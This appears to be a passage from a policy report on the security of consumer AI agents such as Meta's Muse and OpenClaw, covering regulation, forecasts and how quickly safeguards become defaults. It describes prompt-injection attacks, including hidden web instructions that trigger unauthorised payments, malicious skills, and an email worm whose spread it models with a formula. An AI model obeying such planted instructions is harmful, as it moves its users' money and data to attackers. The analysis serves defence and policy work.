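Businesses that welcome agents can set conditions. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and easyJet have signed agreements with Meta that make it easier for Muse to use their apps and websites. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) advises such businesses to specify when the agent needs a customer's confirmation, and to require notice, testing or approval before the agent's supplier removes a confirmation step. If large retailers insist on these terms, they could help make purchases by agents more secure, as Visa did for card payments.

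Premise 3 is therefore most convincing for payments. Banks, payment companies and shops lose money on bad purchases, and they can refuse to deal with a careless agent maker. When an agent sends Marta's private remark to Paul, no business has the same incentive and power to press the maker. We should expect stronger protections for payments sooner than for email and memory.

### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

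The main argument against stricter law is that it could leave users with fewer agents to choose from. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever the company's size. A legal and testing bill of $1 million comes to ten cents a user for a company with 10 million users, but $20 a user for one with 50,000. Meta could easily pay that bill, but a start-up with a safer design might give up.

The effects of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, give this worry some support. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million Android apps and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. According to the encyclopedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*, open-source groups likewise warned that the act would have a "chilling effect" on free software. A volunteer who faced large fines for a flaw in free code might reasonably stop publishing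 it.

The EU responded with the lighter rules for stewards, and it exempted small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Most makers can also assess their own products, which keeps costs down but weakens the check. Anderson found that even outside evaluators tended to be lenient when the vendor chose and paid them. A cheap assessment that everyone passes would put little burden on small makers but would hardly protect users.

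Regulators can avoid much of this cost by choosing simple rules. A ban on shared passwords requires one design change. The card-fraud shift let a small shop with little fraud keep its old terminal and accept the risk. Similarly, a rule that makers must refund purchases nobody requested would let each maker choose among spending caps, better training and clearer prompts. It would also make careless competitors pay for their own mistakes. Voluntary measures do nothing about companies that ignore them. Jeff Crume, an IBM engineer, said in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* that responsible companies will add safeguards to AI models and others won't.

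Large companies could still use security as an excuse to shut out rivals. A platform owner might cite safety to block a competitor's agent while admitting its own. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* identifies such discrimination as a risk under UK competition law. Regulators would need to apply the same security test to the platform's agent as to everyone else's.

Waiting for better evidence can also make a feature harder to restrict, because people come to depend on it. Microsoft found it hard to block macros because its customers had spent decades building spreadsheets that needed them. By December 2026, few people had built much that depended on Muse's "allow always" button, so removing it for messages that contain a home address would still annoy relatively few people.

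## How fast protections may spread: estimates and signs to watch

The expectation that payments will get stronger protections before email and memory do can be tested only if it comes with a date and a way to tell whether it came true. The few published forecasts about agent security that have both show what kinds of mistakes to expect.

### Early predictions and what happened

In spring 2025, Matthew Jagielski, who works on AI security, asked about two dozen researchers at a machine learning conference what was the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. Twelve named a hijacked programming agent writing malicious code, 11 named theft of private data, and only three mentioned an agent with direct control of money (Jagielski, 2025, *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*).

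Several forecasters expected little harm. Juliette Pluto of Google DeepMind predicted that no real attack through planted text would be reported in two major publications. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University guessed that the damage would stay under $10 million, because people wouldn't yet give agents enough access. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich thought criminals had easier ways to make money.

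The doubters seem to have been closer to right. Simon Willison has predicted every six months that a headline-grabbing attack would happen soon, but he admitted in January 2026 that "every six months it doesn't happen" (Willison, 2026, *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*). Zhang's guess can't be scored because nobody has published a total for the damage.

Willison then made the forecast again, this time predicting a "Challenger disaster" in the security of programming agents within a year. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, after NASA had grown used to a known fault because earlier flights had survived it. Willison thinks that people who give agents unrestricted access to their computers are making the same mistake. His worst case is a worm that spreads through the shared code packages programmers install.

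His deadline is January 2027. By early December 2026, real attacks had occurred, but apparently none on that scale. Criminals had filled OpenClaw's store with malicious skills in February. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. Hidden instructions on websites caused agents to make unauthorised payments, and some users lost money.

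Willison also predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing". That was about half right, since Muse and Dots launched with isolation but OpenClaw's sandbox was still optional in the spring.

Pessimists correctly warned that AI agents were vulnerable, but they were wrong about how soon criminals would exploit this. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote that "zero agentic AI systems" were secure against these attacks. His description was fair, but criminals also need enough victims and a reason to prefer these attacks to ordinary fraud.

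An official forecast did better. In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. On the British government's scale, that phrase means a probability of at least 95%. In November 2026 the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Its forecast was easier to get right than Willison's because it predicted that an existing trend would continue, without saying how much attacks would increase.

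### Forecasts that are still open

The security specialist Daniel Miessler gives the most detailed warning in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (2026). He describes an email that makes an agent send its owner's private data to the attacker and then forward the same email to the owner's contacts. If the contacts' agents read it, the cycle repeats. He thinks attackers may be waiting until enough people have AI reading their mail, which he expects in late 2026 or early 2027.

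A worm keeps growing only if each hijacked agent hijacks, on average, more than one other:

*new victims per victim = contacts emailed × share whose agents read the email × attack success rate × share of agents that can send email without approval*

In an invented example, each victim has 200 contacts, 5% of them have agents that read their mail, the attack works 5% of the time, and a quarter of agents can send without approval. Each victim then leads to an average of 0.125 new victims, and the worm dies out. If half of the contacts have such agents and nothing else changes, the number rises to 1.25 and the worm spreads. This supports Miessler's view that the danger depends on adoption. A default that requires approval can also help people who don't use it, because at this higher level of adoption, the number would fall to about 0.63 if only an eighth of agents could send without approval.

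Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) reports a prediction by Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, that abuse of AI agents would account for a quarter of company breaches by 2028. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that 15% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. Because this forecast is about the share of applications affected, growth in the number of applications can't explain the increase.

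Gartner also tells companies that a use is a "no-go zone" if it combines sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication, as the Lisbon booking does. If businesses follow this advice and consumers don't, people could end up using personal agents in riskier ways than they use agents at work.

Forecasting sites offer probabilities, but for somewhat different events. In early 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave a 75% chance of a malfunction that kills at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of damage. Traders in a small prediction market, *AI Warning Signs*, put a 60% chance on an AI system scamming someone out of $500 or more before 2030 without being instructed to. A hijacked Muse might not count towards either, since an attacker would be instructing it.

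Optimists rarely give dates. In 2025 Wen, a Google security manager quoted by Second Thoughts, called real attacks "exceedingly rare" and hoped that layers of protection would let everyday users stop worrying much. People stopped worrying about email viruses in roughly this way, although the viruses still exist. But users can also stop worrying because they don't know what is happening, so their confidence would be poor evidence that Wen was right.

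### From past lags to a probability

The five older protections became defaults one to 27 years after the first widespread harm. We can still use those lags to estimate how fast protections for agents may spread if we choose the right ones and adjust them for how agents differ.

Hosting speeds up delivery, but it shortens the lag less than one might expect because most of the older delays came before the company had decided to act. Even simple repairs can lag. TechRadar reports that Meta fixed the flaws NebuSec found before the team published them. But *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a different flaw that was already public on 22 September, when Meta had yet to issue a patch.

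The lag should be longer for a protection that stops people from doing things, as the macro block did. If no single company controls the product, a protection may never become the default, as with end-to-end encryption for email.

Take the "allow always" button that led Matt Robb's agent to give his home address to strangers. Meta could make such permissions expire, or limit them to named people, unless the user chose otherwise. The chance that it will do so by the end of 2028 can be estimated in six steps:

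1. Choose similar cases. Meta controls the setting, and most tasks would still work. The closest cases are the firewall (one to three years), automatic updates (about five) and two-step login (more than ten). The middle lag is five years.
2. Take off a year for delivery, because Muse is hosted. That leaves four.
3. Halve the result, because agent makers have moved faster so far. Anthropic took five months to turn its reviewer model from a new feature into a default. That leaves two years.
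4. Add a year, because expiring permissions mean more prompts, which users dislike. The estimate is now three years.
5. Turn the lag into a probability. Assume that the chance of a change is the same each month, and that it reaches 50% after three years. About two years remain, so the chance is 1 − 0.5^(2/3), or 37%.
6. Allow for failures, since all the older cases ended in success. If a quarter of similar protections never become defaults, the chance falls to three-quarters of 37%, or about 28%.

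Steps 3, 4 and 6 are judgements, and they affect the final answer more than the historical data does. A lag of 18 months in step 4 would give a final answer of 45%, while a lag of six years would give 15%. The range of 15 to 45% therefore reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure.

The calculation also assumes that nothing dramatic happens. A shock like the Blaster worm could make Meta act within days.

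### Five questions for the end of 2028

An outsider could check the answers to these questions on 31 December 2028, mostly by opening a new account or installing a fresh copy and keeping the default settings. The probabilities are this report's own estimates. The fourth comes from the calculation above, and the others are judgements based on the same considerations.

| Will this be true on 31 December 2028? | This report's own estimate | Main reason it could be wrong |
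|---|---|---|
| The two most-used hosted agents require approval for every payment by default, and software outside the model enforces it | 45–65% | Makers may let small purchases through under a spending cap |
| An outside body has certified one of the three most-used personal agents against a published standard that tests its behaviour | 35–60% | Makers may have no reason to take a test they could fail |
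| A new OpenClaw installation runs commands in a sandbox by default | 35–60% | Its owners may value full access to their own files too much |
| Muse's standing permissions to share personal details expire, or cover only named people, by default | 15–45% | A scandal or a regulator could force the change quickly |
| A single campaign has hijacked at least 10,000 personal agents, or caused at least $10 million in confirmed losses through them | 50–75% | Criminals may still find ordinary fraud easier |

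The answer to the payment question is uncertain, even though Muse and ChatGPT Wallet already ask before purchases. As agents become more reliable, people will want them to reorder coffee without asking. If Meta replaced approval for small purchases with a $20 weekly cap, the answer would be no, although users might be just as safe. Outsiders can answer the question only if makers keep publishing how their controls work, as Sheasha did for Muse.

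How soon personal agents are certified depends on who goes first. AIUC already certifies agents for businesses and could extend its scheme to consumer agents. The EU's requirement for secure defaults, which applies from December 2027, will give makers a reason to look for a recognised test. A certificate for a company's management procedures wouldn't count as certification of the agent itself.

NemoClaw shows that OpenClaw can run inside a sandbox. The obstacle to sandboxing is the project's view that owners should control their own machines. An owner can hold that view and still accept a sandbox they can turn off, so the estimate is close to 50%.

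For the last question, only harm to real users should count. The prediction market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* has a useful rule for security incidents: it excludes any weakness that was reported and fixed before it did damage. NebuSec's break-in to Muse does not count under that rule. The estimate is high because two years is a long time for a product with millions of new users, but it is not higher because it also takes Willison's record into account.

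If premise 2 is right, a major attack in 2027 would make the payment and permission changes more likely. Two years with no major attack and no new defaults would be weak evidence against premise 3, because the makers would have faced little pressure.

### More attacks, and more to attack

Protections have to improve faster than attackers' potential access grows. That access is growing because Muse and Dots are gaining users quickly and each user's agent can reach more than it could before.

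People sometimes don't realise how much a personal agent can access. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She had not knowingly given it access. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones, which often include message text. Reuters reproduced this with help from Signal's staff. Meta says Muse can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. According to the report, Apple and Google are considering tighter controls, which could limit this access without Meta's agreement.

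Britain's cyber agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers are using agent software written for security testing, such as Artex, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These agents search exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little to run.

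These are attacks by agents on organisations, so they don't show that criminals are hijacking more personal agents. The most direct risk is to self-hosted agents. The agency warns that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An abandoned copy of OpenClaw on a rented server may well hold several such keys. The tools could also weaken Rando's argument that prompt injection is too slow to be worth a criminal's time, since software can make the thousands of failed attempts.

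According to the agency, the attackers have exploited no new kinds of weakness, their activity is easy to detect for now, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it. This is more reassuring for a company with security staff than for someone who set up an agent over a weekend.

Annual totals do not show the rise yet. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 337 incidents needed the agency's support in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. The year before, the agency handled 429, nearly half of them nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). If the agency counted the same way in both years, nationally significant incidents more than halved just before the rise began. The next annual figures, due in autumn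 2027, will be the first to include the rise.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports the NCSC's forecast that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. On the government's scale, "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90%.

At the pace Google measured, the number of malicious instructions planted on the web would grow about ninefold in two years. If a user's agent read as many pages as before, attack success rates would have to fall to roughly a ninth of their current level just to keep that user's risk the same. Training might achieve that against attackers who reuse old tricks, since it cut success rates by a factor of four between two recent Anthropic models. Attackers who adapt are harder to stop, and agents will probably read many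 more pages per user.

The risk per task in the main hosted agents will probably fall by the end of 2028, while total losses rise because people give them many more tasks. The risk per user, which users care about most, could rise or fall.

### What to measure

Some of the numbers that would show whether users are getting safer already exist, but the most important ones are missing.

| Measurement | Available in December 2026? | Sign of improvement |
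|---|---|---|
| Protections on by default in a new account | Yes, anyone can check | More of them, with few users switching them off |
| Attack success rates for complete agents | Mostly for the models inside them | A fall against attackers who adapt |
| Hostile text that agents read | Only a count of some web pages | Growth slower than the fall in success rates |
| Confirmed hijackings and losses per million active users | No | A fall for two years in a row |
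| Time for self-hosted copies to install a security fix | No good public figures | Most copies fixed within days |

Google's scan shows why even counting planted instructions is difficult. Google found that most of the matches were examples in research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. The scan left out social media, which Google plans to study separately, and could not cover private email, where an attacker can target one person.

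Counts of software flaws are easier to find but also easier to misread. Pirch and colleagues cite more than 100 officially catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, five of them critical, while the database that Singapore's regulator used listed over 400 at about the same time. Either number could rise because the software is getting worse or because more people are looking for flaws. A measure of how long owners remain exposed to each flaw would be more informative.

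Reported incidents have a similar problem. Lynette Owens, a consumer educator at the security organisation TrendLife, told CBS News that prompt injection incidents had increased, but gave no figures. Nobody reports an attack that stays hidden, so reports could rise simply because makers had become better at detecting hijacked agents. The OECD's monitor relies on news coverage, which depends partly on what journalists find interesting.

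Meta and OpenAI are best placed to fill the gap. They know how many people use their agents, and they can see some of the attacks their filters stop and some that get through. Every six months, each could publish its confirmed hijackings and refunds per million active users, using a shared definition. Banks could check part of this by recording whether an agent made a disputed purchase, which a general fraud category doesn't show. The British government could also ask for these figures. It has committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor uncontrolled AI bots, according to Infosecurity Magazine.
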